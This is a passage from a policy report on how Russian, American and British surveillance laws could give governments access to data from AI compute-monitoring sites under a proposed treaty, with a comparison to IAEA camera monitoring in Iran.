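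The rules have since become stricter. The longer metadata period for internet services began in January 2026, and new technical standards for SORM followed in May. The Record's *Russia upgrades rules for its digital spy system* reported that these standards expanded the data officers can search, including passport details and coordinates. Meduza first reported the same, but later compared the documents and found that a 2018 order already required telecom operators to provide all of it. Meduza's correction is more convincing because it names the earlier order. The new standards did add technical specifications for connecting other organisations with their own networks, such as banks and data centres, to the FSB. In October 2026 the digital ministry proposed further expanding data retention by telecom operators, according to Meduza's *Russia says it's fighting scammers*.

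### What SORM can read

Much internet traffic is now encrypted, so SORM cannot read it on its own. More than 80% of websites use HTTPS, which encrypts the connection between the visitor and the site. Aris quotes a complaint in a 2024 report from an interior ministry university in St Petersburg that such sites were "inaccessible for monitoring by SORM-3".

HTTPS protects a message only until it reaches the company that runs the site. Large Russian platforms such as Yandex and VKontakte must hand over encryption keys, so the FSB can read their users' messages. With end-to-end encryption, the company has no useful keys to hand over. A former FSB officer said SORM could detect the use of WhatsApp but not decrypt the data. An officer could still read the messages on a seized phone.

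Metadata remain visible in every case. A virtual private network (VPN) sends traffic through an encrypted tunnel to another server. This can hide which sites a person visits, but the operator and the FSB can still see the tunnel. Timofei Dubrovskikh, a researcher at the digital rights group RKS Global, told The Record that SORM is valuable mainly for linking phones, accounts, IP addresses and places to particular people, and less for the content of messages.

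### An encrypted feed from the example site

Suppose the example site is in Russia, and the treaty body's cameras and meters encrypt their readings so that only its headquarters abroad can decrypt them. The feed leaves the building through a Russian telecom operator. The FSB could copy all of it without the site's operator, the tenants or the treaty body finding out, but it would get no pictures and no power readings. (Separate rules on hosting companies and stored databases might give it other ways in.)

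The telecom operator might also have to store the encrypted feed for six months. If the site had a hundred cameras, each sending 2 megabits per second, the feed would total about 2.2 terabytes a day and nearly 400 terabytes over the six months. If the FSB obtained a long-lived key from a stolen device or a bribed employee, it could read the stored data as well as anything sent later. The instruments could limit the damage by changing keys often and destroying the old ones.

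Russia might openly demand encryption keys, as it did from Telegram. The legal definition of an internet communication organiser covers anyone who runs a system for receiving or transmitting electronic messages on the internet. Meter readings fit poorly because the storage duty concerns internet users' messages. A website where engineers send reports to the treaty body fits much better. The treaty could settle this by exempting the treaty body's systems from the register of organisers and from decryption demands.

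Even without keys, the FSB would know how much data the feed carried at each moment. Video software usually sends only what has changed since the last frame, so a camera sends more data when something moves. From the volume, the FSB could tell when people entered the machine halls and roughly how long they stayed. Meters that report only changes would similarly show when the site became busy. If each instrument had its own address, the FSB could follow each one and match it to a tenant. Sending all the readings over one encrypted connection would reveal only the total and make it hard to pick out the news organisation's machines.

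The timing of the traffic would reveal more about the inspectors than about the tenants. A request from headquarters followed by a large upload would suggest that an analyst had asked for extra footage. After some months the FSB might know how often the treaty body checked each hall, at what hours, and which events made it look more closely, which would help a government that planned to cheat. The treaty body could hide both timing and volume by sending a constant stream, padded with meaningless data during quiet periods, but each camera would then need as much capacity all day as it does at its busiest moment.

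Padding does not hide the addresses at either end. This hardly matters for the sensor feed, since Russia itself would have declared the site and would know that it sends data to the treaty body. The FSB can also already watch the site's ordinary traffic, including its tenants' connections, so an encrypted feed would add little to what it knows about the tenants.

Addresses are much more dangerous for a whistleblower. Suppose an engineer at an undeclared data centre uses a home connection to send an encrypted report to the treaty body. The FSB could not read the report, but the telecom operator would keep a record of the connection for three years, along with the customer's name, home address and passport number. If inspectors then asked to visit the site, an FSB officer could search for everyone who had contacted the treaty body's servers in the preceding months. Few people in Russia would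 have a reason to contact them, and even fewer would also work in a data centre. A VPN would help only if many other people used the same one. The engineer might be safer talking to a resident inspector in person, if both left their phones at home, because SORM also records location.

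## Russian access to hosting companies and stored databases

Encryption can stop the FSB from reading a monitoring feed as it leaves a data centre, but the centre's operator can read most of the files it stores about customers, machines and payments. Russian law requires many companies to connect such files to FSB equipment, and since 1 April 2026 the FSB has also had the right to copies of any organisation's databases. None of these rules mentions AI treaties, so the claims below about treaty records are inferences from the rules' wording.

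### Storage inside Russia

Federal Law 242-FZ, in force since September 2015, requires anyone who collects Russian citizens' personal data to store it in databases in Russia. It applies to ordinary companies, whereas China's Cybersecurity Law requires local storage only from operators of critical infrastructure.

The best-known target was LinkedIn, an American company. Roskomnadzor, the Russian communications regulator, sued it for keeping Russian users' data abroad. A Moscow court ordered a block in August 2016, a higher court upheld the order in November, and internet providers then cut off the site. LinkedIn had no office in Russia, so blocking was the main penalty available. Foreign companies still risk being blocked. After Russia put Apple on its register of internet communication services, Udinmwen reported that the company could face service bans. A treaty body has no Russian customers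 to lose, but a block on its servers would stop the sensor data from arriving.

Russia tightened its data localization rule from 1 July 2025. The old wording required companies to use databases in Russia, and some companies took this to allow a parallel database abroad. The new wording forbids companies from using foreign databases when collecting the data. A company can still send a copy abroad afterwards if it notifies Roskomnadzor. A bill that passed its first reading in December 2025 would require companies to obtain certain information from the foreign side before they notify, according to Pepeliaev Group's *Restrictions and measures of state support for business* (2025).

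If the example site were in Russia, footage of its Russian technicians would be personal data, so a camera that sent pictures straight to the treaty body's headquarters would appear to break the 2025 rule. A recorder in the building would satisfy the rule but leave a copy that the FSB could obtain.

The treaty could set aside Russia's data localization rule. According to a summary of the personal data law by Secure Controls Framework, a compliance project, Russia's international treaties take precedence over that law, but decisions of intergovernmental bodies are unenforceable if they contradict the Russian Constitution. MIRI's draft lets the treaty body choose its monitoring methods. If the body later chose cameras with no local storage, Russia could object to the decision on constitutional grounds, so putting the exemption in the treaty itself would be safer.

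### From telecom companies to data centres

The FSB's direct access began with telecom operators and has spread to organisations that run their own networks. Many large networks have an autonomous system number, which identifies them to other networks and lets them announce their own block of IP addresses. According to Meduza, organisations with these numbers may include data centres, hosting providers (companies that rent out servers), banks, universities, research institutes and corporations such as Gazprom.

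Russia's "sovereign internet" law of 2019 first brought these organisations under FSB oversight. Amendments in 2023 made them keep records of users' dealings with their systems for three years and provide them to the FSB. The records cover:

- paid services and the payments for them
- everything users do in the organisation's information system, such as registering, logging in or placing an order
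- detailed information about users, from registration details to location
- technical data that the user's device and the organisation's system exchange automatically

Russia has had separate specifications for hosting providers' SORM equipment since 2023. In July 2025 it made communications and information providers liable under rules that include government access to data. Digital Policy Alert's *Amendment to Code of Administrative Offences on digital communications* lists cloud computing, storage and databases among the activities affected.

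The operator of the example site would probably fall into both groups, because it rents out machines and a site of that size would likely have its own addresses. The FSB could then see when the biotechnology firm opened its account, what it pays, and when and from where its engineers log in. It is less clear whether starting a training run on a rented machine counts as an action in the operator's information system. Meduza's examples all concern a customer's dealings with the company, not what the customer does with the product.

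The digital ministry's order of May 2026 added no new categories of data. Early press accounts, which Meduza repeated and later corrected, wrongly said it expanded the list for telecom operators. The order couldn't expand the separate list for other network owners either, because a government decree had set that list almost three years earlier and a ministry cannot amend a government decree.

The order mainly gave network owners a technical format. According to a report accompanying the draft in 2024, organisations had lacked the procedures to send the FSB everything the law required. The order probably still increased what the FSB receives in practice, because data centres that already had a duty to connect but no specification for doing so now have one.

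Other industries are following. Meduza's *How Russia’s central bank plans to give the FSB access*, from November 2026, lists postal services and freight forwarders among the organisations that need their own system for sending data to the FSB. Forwarders arrange the transport of goods, so their records could show where AI chips were shipped, including chips undeclared to the treaty body.

Two cases show that the FSB prefers continuous access to data over requesting it case by case. *User X with driver Y traveled from point A to point B* (Konttinen, Reiter and Dmitriev, 2023) reported that the FSB would get round-the-clock access to data from Yandex's taxi service from September 2023, and that this would affect passengers in Israel and Europe as well as Russia. Meduza's *Russia's FSB gets round-the-clock access to crypto exchange customer data* (2026) reported that cryptocurrency exchanges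 will have to provide the same access from March 2027, although banks and other market participants had asked to provide data only on request.

They had also asked for a ban on FSB access to private keys, the secret numbers that authorise payments from customers' wallets. The central bank declined to add one and said it had agreed its approach with "the authorized agency". Anyone with such a key could make payments as well as see them. Treaty instruments such as cameras and meters have a similar weakness. They can prove that their readings are genuine by signing them with a secret key, but anyone who obtained that key could forge readings, so the operator should never hold a copy.

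The clearest example of such a connection is at Mosenergosbyt, an electricity supplier that sells about 8.9% of the electricity used in Russia and serves 430,000 business and institutional sites. According to The Moscow Times' Russian service, the company already gives the FSB customers' registration details, login times and payments, and plans to add 31 items, including password changes and failed payments. The data go to the FSB "on request or automatically".

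The current list includes the fact that a customer has submitted a meter reading, but it does not clearly include the reading itself. If the FSB does get the readings, it would know roughly how busy the example site was. The site's chips would use about 10 gigawatt-hours in a month at full power, and much less if half of them were idle. A total for the building would not show which tenant was busy, but treaty meters in each hall could come much closer to showing this.

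### The power to copy databases

The 2026 power extends to files that no SORM equipment covers. It comes from an amendment to Article 15 of the FSB law that members of parliament added to a bill on weapon permits at its second reading. The security committee of the State Duma, the lower house, approved the text in December 2025, according to Interfax's *FSB to gain access to copies of Russian organizations' databases* (2025).

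FSB offices may receive free copies of all or part of organisations' databases "containing information necessary to fulfill the obligations assigned to those offices", in Meduza's translation. This test is very broad, and the provision does not single out any industry or type of data. The FSB's work includes counter-terrorism and counter-intelligence, and a site with foreign inspectors and foreign tenants would easily qualify as a subject for counter-intelligence.

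Under the committee's text, the FSB's director, a deputy director or the head of a regional office issues the order. Previously, according to Interfax, law enforcement agencies obtained companies' databases through court decisions or special regimes such as SORM. The Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine's *putin Has Turned the fsb into a State Within a State* (2026) says the FSB no longer needs a court order. Ukraine is at war with Russia and has an interest in presenting Russian law at its worst, but its reading on this point fits the text, which gives judges no role.

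A 2024 draft decree was much narrower than the amended FSB law. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russian state to gain greater access to personal data stored by businesses* (2024) says the decree would let the authorities demand data about customers and staff only in anonymised form, for purposes such as emergencies, terrorism prevention and social research. The amended FSB law, as quoted, does not require names to be removed.

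The amendment does include some limits. The FSB must destroy a copy once it has served its purpose, officials are liable for unlawful use, and the copying should not interfere with a company's lawful business. The duty to destroy is weak in counter-intelligence because an officer can nearly always say the purpose continues. The interference rule might help an operator resist a demand that would take its machines offline, but exporting a list of chips would hardly disturb its business.

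The text Interfax published contains no procedure for refusing an order. An operator could argue that the FSB did not need a particular database, and it might try to sue under Russia's general rules for challenging official decisions. But in the Telegram case, the Russian courts sided with the FSB against both the company and its users.

It is uncertain how often the FSB has used the power. The Ukrainian article appeared two days after the power took effect, and Meduza's explainer, published about two months later, describes what the law permits but gives no example of an order. A company that had handed over its customer files would have little reason to announce it, so the lack of examples is only weak evidence that the power has gone unused.

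The exception for SORM covers databases that state bodies already access through their own equipment, so it prevents redundant copying but does not protect anyone's privacy. Its wording may leave a gap, because it seems to exempt the entire database from the copying power, even though a SORM server with access to that database sends the FSB only some of its contents. An operator that stored workload declarations in its customer database might argue that the FSB could not order a copy of the database, and that the SORM format had no field for the declarations. This argument probably wouldn't work for long, because organisations must agree their SORM plans with the FSB's regional office, which could ask for a different arrangement.

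Copied databases are most useful to a security service when it can combine them. *Russian Security Service Planned AI Tool to Track Media* (Feoktistov and Koroleva, 2026) describes leaked documents about an AI assistant meant to merge media monitoring with restricted databases, so that officers could search for people and events. The contractor never delivered a working system. The FSB's technical ability may therefore lag well behind its legal powers, though matching a list of chips to a list of customers needs only an ordinary database.

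### Existing registers of hardware

Russia already keeps some lists that resemble a compute registry, mainly to control cryptocurrency mining, in which specialised computers perform large numbers of calculations to earn digital money. The Federal Tax Service removed 375 participants from its register of miners in the first nine months of 2026, according to the Russian business site RB.RU, and the number of registered miners fell for the first time since 2024. CNews reported that 65% of those removed had left for reasons other than breaking the law.

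That register lists participants rather than the chips that the treaty's registry would cover. A closer model is the register of mining equipment that the energy ministry, the tax service and the digital ministry drew up in 2025 to help find miners through their electricity use. From 1 March 2027, a state system will also record the identifiers of permitted mobile devices, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in amendments to Federal Law on Communications*.

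The FSB can consult all of these without the new power. Before the amendment, Article 15 gave it free access to the information systems and databases of state bodies, as Interfax notes. The FSB would have the same access to the national compute registry, because a Russian ministry would compile it.

The departures from the miners' register point to a practical problem for a treaty. The tax service mainly loses a taxpayer when a miner leaves its register, but when an operator leaves a compute registry, someone has to find out where its chips went. The FSB's access to forwarders' and electricity suppliers' records would help Russia trace the chips. It would also let Russia check how much ordinary business files revealed about a hidden site before inspectors asked for them.

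### What the FSB could copy at the example site

Russia's access to each database depends on who owns it and where it is. The table shows how the older rules on access to state databases, the SORM duties and the 2026 copying power would apply to the site's records, assuming the treaty grants no immunity.

| Record | Holder | Could the FSB obtain it? |
|---|---|---|
| National compute registry | Russian ministry | Yes, through its older access to state databases |
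| The site's own chip list | Operator | Yes, by ordering a copy |
| Workload declarations | Operator | Yes, by ordering a copy |
| Tenants' accounts, logins and payments | Operator | Yes, through SORM |
| Code and data submitted for approval of a training run | Russian ministry, if it keeps a copy | Yes, through its older access to state databases |
| Encrypted footage and readings | Treaty body's recorder at the site | Perhaps a copy, but not a readable one without the key |
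| The treaty body's central archive | Headquarters abroad | No |

The FSB would learn different things from the two chip lists. The national registry covers every declared cluster but is up to 90 days old. The operator's own list is probably current and may show which machines each tenant rents, because the operator needs that information for billing and repairs. If the FSB copied the registry four times a year, it would know as much about the registry's contents as the treaty body does, but it would need the operator's files to follow tenants from week to week.

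The FSB would learn more from workload declarations than from ordinary account records, because declarations describe what customers do with the chips. Account records would show that a news organisation rents forty machines, while a declaration might add that it uses them to search a large set of documents. An officer investigating a leak could then ask for the login records from the weeks of the search. An operator could object that a folder of declarations isn't a "database", but this objection would be weak if the treaty required declarations in a standard format, because a computer could then search them.

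The FSB's copying power applies to any database an organisation has. If a treaty required operators to keep new files, the FSB could copy them without any change in Russian law.

It is less clear whether the power covers the sealed recorder. A treaty body with equipment in Russia is an organisation in the ordinary sense, and Interfax describes the power as covering organisations located in the country. Video files may not count as a database, although an indexed archive of readings would. The quoted text entitles the FSB to copies but does not oblige anyone to decrypt them, so an officer would still need the key to read an encrypted archive. An immunity for the treaty body's equipment and archives would settle these points, but it would not cover the operator's own files.

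The operator would know about an order to copy its database, unlike interception through SORM. The tenants and the treaty body would depend on the operator to tell them. The text reported by Interfax does not forbid the operator from doing so, but another measure could make it dangerous. On 3 November 2026 the FSB extended its list of information that is not a state secret but that foreign sources could use against Russia's security. Spreading such information is illegal and can lead to designation as a "foreign agent" or, in particular circumstances, to prosecution for secret cooperation with foreigners or treason, according to *Rozrost Lewiatana. Nowe uprawnienia Federalnej Służby Bezpieczeństwa FR* (2026), an analysis by the Warsaw research centre OSW. If the list covered computing infrastructure or the FSB's own activities, an employee who told the treaty body which files the FSB had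 copied could go to prison.

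## American and British powers to compel access

American and British intelligence services also have secret powers over companies that hold data, though courts in both countries sometimes rule against the services. The United States matters most because it hosts much of the world's AI computing. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2025 that about three-quarters of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it had counted was in the United States, compared with 15% in China. None of the laws below mentions AI treaties, so applying them to treaty data is an inference.

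MIRI's draft treaty would give the United States the treaty body's files, so US surveillance laws would matter mainly for other material, such as tenants' messages. Britain, like Russia, would depend on its own laws for access.

### Section 702

Section 702, which Congress added to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) in 2008, lets American agencies collect foreigners' communications with the help of companies in the United States. The target must be a non-American whom the agency reasonably believes to be abroad, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025). The agency doesn't have to suspect the target of wrongdoing, but its purpose must be to gather foreign intelligence. This covers attacks, weapons proliferation, spying and drug trafficking, along with information about foreign powers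 that relates to American defence, security or foreign affairs.

Once a year, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence send a certification to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which works in secret. The certification sets out how agencies will choose targets, handle Americans' information and search what they collect. The court can require changes or approve the programme for up to a year, but no judge approves individual targets. Agencies reported about 290,000 targets for 2024.

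The government then issues directives to companies, which must help with the collection and keep it secret. A company can challenge a directive before the court. The court can order a company to comply and punish it for contempt if it refuses.

An AI treaty body with headquarters abroad could itself become a target of surveillance. In 2014 the Washington Post published a leaked 2010 certification that allowed the National Security Agency (NSA) to gather intelligence about the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check nuclear sites.

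### The wider definition of 2024

Section 702 applies only to "electronic communication service providers". In 2022 a company whose name is still secret persuaded the surveillance court that it did not fit the definition, and an appeals court agreed in 2023. The New York Times reported that the dispute concerned cloud-computing data centres, according to a coalition letter published by the Brennan Center, a legal institute that campaigns for limits on surveillance.

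Congress responded in April 2024 by widening the definition. It had covered telecom carriers, email and messaging services, companies that store or process data for the public, and other communication providers with access to messages. Congress added any other service provider with access to equipment that is or may be used to carry or store communications, along with "custodians" of such companies. Hotels, homes, community facilities and restaurants are exempt.

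ZwillGen, an American law firm, warned that "custodian" in an earlier draft could include a company that supplied equipment or cleaned the building. In ZwillGen's view, that draft would have covered data centres, business landlords and colocation providers, which house their customers' machines. The firm called the later version, with its exemptions, "a marginal improvement".

The Brennan Center argued that most of these businesses, unlike Gmail, could not pick out one person's messages, so they would have to let the NSA use their equipment and trust the agency to keep only foreign targets' communications. That would be close to the direct access that Russia's FSB has through SORM, although an American company would have received a directive it could contest.

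The Department of Justice (2024) called the change a technical amendment, "narrowly tailored" to a problem the court had identified. In the Congressional Record's *Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act Explanatory Statement* (2024), the Senate Intelligence Committee said that it intended the new wording to cover only the type of service in the court case, and that the government planned to use it on an "extremely small" number of companies. The department promised Congress a classified list of these companies and a report every six months. Targeting anyone inside the United States remained illegal.

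These assurances describe how officials planned to use the power, whereas the critics objected to what the text permits. The critics' reading of the text is stronger, since the definition isn't limited to one type of service. However, no public evidence shows that the government has used the power more widely than officials said it would. A proposed Senate amendment, reproduced by the campaign group Restore the Fourth, would have written such a limit into law, but it identified the service only by referring to the redacted court opinions. Reformers were still trying to repeal the wider definition through the U.S. Senate's *Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026* (2026).

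The dispute has limited importance for the example site because its operator rents out computing capacity, so it probably counted as a company that processes data for the public even under the 2008 text. The reported ruling on cloud data centres casts some doubt on this, but the 2024 wording largely removes it. That wording makes a bigger difference for a landlord with no computers of its own, or for a contractor that maintains the treaty body's cameras and network meters.

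### Congress lets the law lapse

Section 702 was due to expire on 20 April 2026. Congress extended it by ten days, and on 29 April the House passed a three-year renewal by 235 votes to 191. According to ABC News' *House passes 3-year FISA reauthorization that will face challenges in the Senate* (2026), the bill increased penalties for abuse and required the FBI to give written statements for searches about Americans. The Senate declined to take up the bill, and the two chambers instead agreed on a second extension, of about six weeks, as The Washington Times (2026) reported.

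A Senate vote to begin debate on a renewal failed on 5 June, according to Roll Call's *FISA reauthorization stalls in early-morning Senate vote* (2026). The House failed to pass another short extension on 11 June, and the law lapsed the next day. The main dispute was whether agencies should need a warrant to search the collected data for information about Americans. President Trump had also lost Democratic votes by choosing Bill Pulte, a mortgage official and loyalist, to lead the intelligence director's office temporarily.

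But the surveillance continued. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that existing orders and directives remain valid until they expire, and that the court reportedly approved another year of collection in March. Agencies can therefore continue collecting until 17 March 2027, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026).

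Some commentators thought companies might now refuse to help. A company that refused would probably lose in court, because the surveillance court held in 2008 that directives issued under an earlier law remained in force after that law expired, and the current transition rules also preserve companies' protection from lawsuits.

Baratta (2026) reports in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* that Senator Mike Rounds described a plan in November to attach a renewal of Section 702 to the annual defence bill. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, also wanted to act before the new Congress met, because he expected it to pass "a very different 702". Senator Ron Wyden and other critics opposed a quick renewal without major reforms. Congress had not renewed the law by 20 November.

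Without a broader surveillance authority, the government generally needs a separate court order for each target under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), with probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. However, the Attorney General can approve up to a year of surveillance without a court order if it collects only technical signals from property that a foreign power openly and exclusively controls. FISA's definition of a foreign power includes bodies that foreign governments openly direct, so officials might argue that a treaty body's locked equipment room counts as such property.

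### A foreign tenant in Virginia

Suppose the example site is in Virginia, home to the world's largest cluster of data centres, and the biotechnology firm's engineers connect to it from abroad. Section 702 would not let American analysts target the site or anyone in it. They could target the firm if they expected to obtain foreign intelligence, for instance because it studied dangerous viruses or worked for a foreign government. Wanting to help an American competitor would not be a sufficient reason. A 2022 executive order expressly ruled out that purpose, but a president can revoke the order.

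The operator would receive a directive that identified the firm's accounts. It could copy the traffic between the engineers and their rented machines but might be unable to read much of it, since operators normally cannot inspect a tenant's work. The NSA might then ask for access to the equipment, as the Brennan Center feared. The firm would learn of the collection only if prosecutors used the results against it. The operator could challenge the directive in court, but it would bear the cost and risk on the firm's behalf and could not tell the firm.

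The treaty would help American intelligence analysts choose whom to target. Workload declarations would show which foreign firms trained large models in the United States, and roughly for what purpose. As the host state, the American government would already have each firm's code and laboratory data for its larger training runs. Section 702 could also give the government the engineers' emails and their smaller experiments. A directive aimed at the firm would not cover camera footage or power readings, because these are not the firm's communications, but the government would get them from the treaty body.

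The analysts cannot target the news organisation if it is American, but they can target a source abroad and collect that person's emails with its reporters. An FBI agent would normally need the deputy director's approval to search for those emails using the organisation's name.

Without a renewal, the analysts would need an individual order for the biotechnology firm after March 2027, and an ordinary company would not qualify because it is neither a foreign power nor an agent of one. They could still collect the firm's traffic on networks outside the United States under Executive Order 12333, which does not require approval from the surveillance court.

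### The CLOUD Act and national security letters

Moving the firm's files to another country would not necessarily protect them. In 2013 American investigators served Microsoft with a warrant for emails on a server in Dublin. Microsoft refused, and an appeals court ruled in 2016 that the warrant did not apply abroad. Congress passed the CLOUD Act in March 2018, while the case was before the Supreme Court. The act requires communication and cloud companies under American jurisdiction to produce data in their "possession, custody, or control" wherever they store it.

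Investigators still need a legal order under the Act, and to obtain the content of messages they normally need a warrant from a judge, based on probable cause. In this respect a customer has more protection than under Section 702, where no judge considers the individual target.

For treaty data, the nationality of the cloud company could matter as much as the location of the disks. If an American company ran the example site in Ireland, an American warrant could cover its files on the site's tenants. The same could apply to the treaty body's central archive if an American company stored it in Geneva. The treaty body could guard against this by encrypting the archive and keeping the keys itself, because the CLOUD Act does not require a company to decrypt data that it cannot read. Immunity for the archive and its contractors would also help protect the data.

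An American company at a site in China could face conflicting legal obligations, since China's Data Security Law forbids it to give locally stored data to foreign law enforcement without approval. The CLOUD Act allows companies to contest a demand that would break foreign law, but its special procedure applies only to countries that have an agreement with Washington, such as Britain. China has no agreement, so the company would have to rely on the courts' general willingness to consider foreign law.

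The FBI can issue a national security letter without a judge's approval to obtain a customer's name, address, length of service and certain transaction records, but not the content of messages. It can forbid the recipient to tell the customer, and the recipient can contest both the demand and the ban on disclosure in court. At the example site, the FBI might use a letter to learn who had rented a group of machines and for how long. The operator could object that the relevant statute covers communication services, not the rental of computing power.

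### Britain's notice to Apple

Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets the government order a company to maintain the technical ability to help investigators. A judicial commissioner must approve the order, called a technical capability notice, and officials then need a warrant to obtain anyone's data. The government gave Apple a technical capability notice in January 2025. According to court documents described in Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor*, the notice covered iCloud users worldwide and required Apple to remove encryption where "reasonably practicable".

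The dispute concerned Advanced Data Protection, Apple's optional end-to-end encryption for iCloud, which Apple withdrew from the United Kingdom in February 2025. Computer Weekly wrote that Apple did this rather than comply, whereas Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, wrote that the withdrawal appeared to amount to compliance. Both descriptions are partly right. Without the feature, Apple has the keys to ordinary British accounts and can answer a warrant, but the withdrawal did not make accounts in other countries any more accessible.

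Apple challenged the notice at the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court for surveillance cases. The government wanted to keep even the existence of the case secret. Hogarth and Milford (2025), two of Apple's barristers, reported that in April 2025 the tribunal refused to allow this, finding that revealing the bare details of the case would not damage national security as the government claimed.

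American politicians also objected to the notice, and Trump compared it to "something that you hear about with China". The British government replaced it with an order reportedly limited to British users, and in October 2025 the tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim with both sides' agreement. By August 2026 Apple had returned to the tribunal to fight the narrower order, according to *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order* (Constantin, 2026).

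For almost two years, ministers would neither confirm nor deny that the government had given Apple a notice. In February 2026 the British information regulator, the ICO, upheld that position in *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026), a decision on a freedom of information request. The tribunal disagreed on 19 November 2026. It confirmed that Apple had received a notice and found that official confirmation would add little to what hostile readers already knew from the press.

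The tribunal has not yet decided whether the notice is lawful, and the notice's contents are still secret. According to Anoni.net's *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), a hearing is expected in the first half of 2027. Apple argues that the Act cannot regulate the security features a company offers, and that the notice interferes too much with rights under the European Convention on Human Rights. New British customers still cannot turn on Advanced Data Protection. Existing users will have to turn it off, but Apple has set no deadline.

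The government replied that the notice "simply requires" Apple to keep providing help it has given police for years, and that officials never have direct access to a company's systems. The lack of direct access distinguishes the British system from SORM. The claim about existing help is harder to accept for accounts with Advanced Data Protection, because Apple would have to redesign the feature to get the keys. The European Court of Human Rights objected to a similar duty in the Telegram case against Russia. British courts must take that court's rulings into account, so the judgment may help Apple, although Britain's controls on individual requests are better than Russia's.

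A notice of this kind could weaken the encryption on a monitoring feed from a site in Britain. If a British telecom or software company supplied the encryption, the government might order the company to keep a means of decrypting the feed and forbid it from telling the treaty body. The treaty body could avoid this by controlling the software and keys itself.

### Safeguards compared

The table sets the American and British powers beside the main Chinese and Russian ones.

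| | United States, Section 702 | Britain, notice and warrant | China, security demands | Russia, SORM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the company know? | Yes | Yes | Yes, if officers ask it for data | Not of individual searches |
| Does a judge approve first? | The yearly procedures, but not each target | Yes, a judicial commissioner | No | On paper, but officers need not show the order |
| Can the company challenge it? | Yes, and one company won | Yes; Apple's case is pending | No published case of a challenge to an intelligence demand | It never receives the request |
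| What statistics exist? | Yearly numbers of targets and some searches | Yearly numbers of warrants | None for intelligence demands | Some court totals |

The clearest difference is that an American company refused a secret directive and won in two courts, and the government later published redacted versions of both opinions. Congress undid that victory the following year by changing the definition in an open vote, but the public still doesn't know officially what kind of company the vote was about.

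American safeguards have also failed in more serious ways. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Bush administration collected communications in bulk outside FISA because it considered the Act's procedures too burdensome. It sought the surveillance court's approval only after the programme became public in 2005. The temptation to act without legislation remains, as when two Republican committee chairmen, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, asked Secretary of State Marco Rubio in June 2026 to have an executive order drafted, "if necessary", to replace the lapsed powers.

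Even when agencies went through the court, they broke its rules. A court opinion released in 2023 described more than 278,000 improper FBI searches of Section 702 data. Searches about Americans have since fallen sharply, but CyberScoop reported that the figures were disputed because the FBI had not counted some uses of a filtering tool as searches. In 2007 the Justice Department's inspector general found that the FBI had also misused national security letters and reported too few of them to Congress.

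Leaks, inspectors and the court itself exposed these failures, which is more scrutiny than Russia or China offers. But most of the American rules protect Americans. The limits on FBI searches mainly concern Americans' names and details, and the ban on targeting people in the United States does not protect an engineer in Shanghai or Munich. If a Chinese firm rented machines in Virginia, their operator could go to court and the firm could see yearly statistics, but no judge would have considered whether the NSA had a good reason to read the firm's messages. Chinese negotiators could fairly ask for the same protection for their firms' treaty records in Virginia that American negotiators want for American firms' records in Guizhou.

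## Nuclear and chemical monitoring data held in host states

International inspectors have collected nuclear and chemical data inside other states for decades. Their confidentiality rules mainly serve to stop the treaty body from leaking a country's secrets, and do little to stop a government from reading its own companies' records. In two well-documented disputes, over cameras in Iran and radiation detectors in Russia, the host state kept data from the inspectors. None of these rules mentions AI, so applying them to an AI treaty is an inference.

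### Iran's sealed recordings

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitored Iran under two sets of rules. A binding safeguards agreement, in force since 1974, covers nuclear material. Iran's 2015 nuclear deal with six world powers added cameras and meters in other places, such as workshops that make parts for the centrifuges that enrich uranium. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began to drop its commitments a year later.

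In January 2021 Iran told the IAEA about a new law that would end all inspections beyond the safeguards agreement. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, offered to negotiate and accepted in advance that any arrangement must be compatible with Iranian law, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021). On 21 February the two sides agreed that the monitoring equipment would keep running for up to three months. Inspectors could service it, but the recordings would stay in Iran under seal, and the IAEA would get them only if Iran returned to the 2015 nuclear deal.

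When the three months ended, hardline members of parliament demanded that Iran delete the footage, and the speaker said the IAEA would have no right to see it, according to The Iran Primer. The next day, Iran renewed the arrangement for one month. Under a September 2021 statement quoted by Alghadeer TV, inspectors could replace the storage media, which would stay in Iran under the joint seals of the IAEA and Iran's atomic energy organisation. The seals gave Iran little chance to study or alter the footage unnoticed, but they also prevented the IAEA from viewing it.

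The seals could not protect the recordings from destruction. In June 2021 apparent sabotage, which Iran blamed on Israel, damaged the cameras at a centrifuge workshop in Karaj. Iran removed them and did not let the IAEA examine them until September, when inspectors found that one camera's storage unit was missing, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran, IAEA Resolve Access Dispute*. Grossi doubted that the unit had simply vanished.

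Iran agreed in December to new cameras at Karaj, but its security and judicial experts were to examine a sample first, according to PIR Center's *IAEA, Iranian Nuclear Facilities And Missing Videos* (2021). Grossi showed journalists a camera that month, apparently to answer Iranian claims that hackers could use the cameras for spying. The Jerusalem Post quoted him as saying that a cyberattack was "not possible" because the camera was not connected to a network, and that physical tampering would leave a trace.

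On 8 June 2022 Iran told the IAEA to remove equipment not covered by the safeguards agreement, including 27 cameras. About 40 cameras covered by the agreement stayed in place, according to World Nuclear News' *Iran to remove monitoring cameras*. Inspectors began removing the 27 cameras the next day and left them, with their data, in sealed storage at the same sites.

### What the IAEA lost

Inspectors try to keep "continuity of knowledge", an unbroken record that lets them rule out unseen production or movement. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022) said that the missing Karaj data had already made it impossible to compile a complete record of some centrifuge parts. The remaining footage would still have been useful for checking whatever Iran later declared. But the agency gave itself only three to four weeks to reinstall the cameras, after which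 it would need much stricter inspections.

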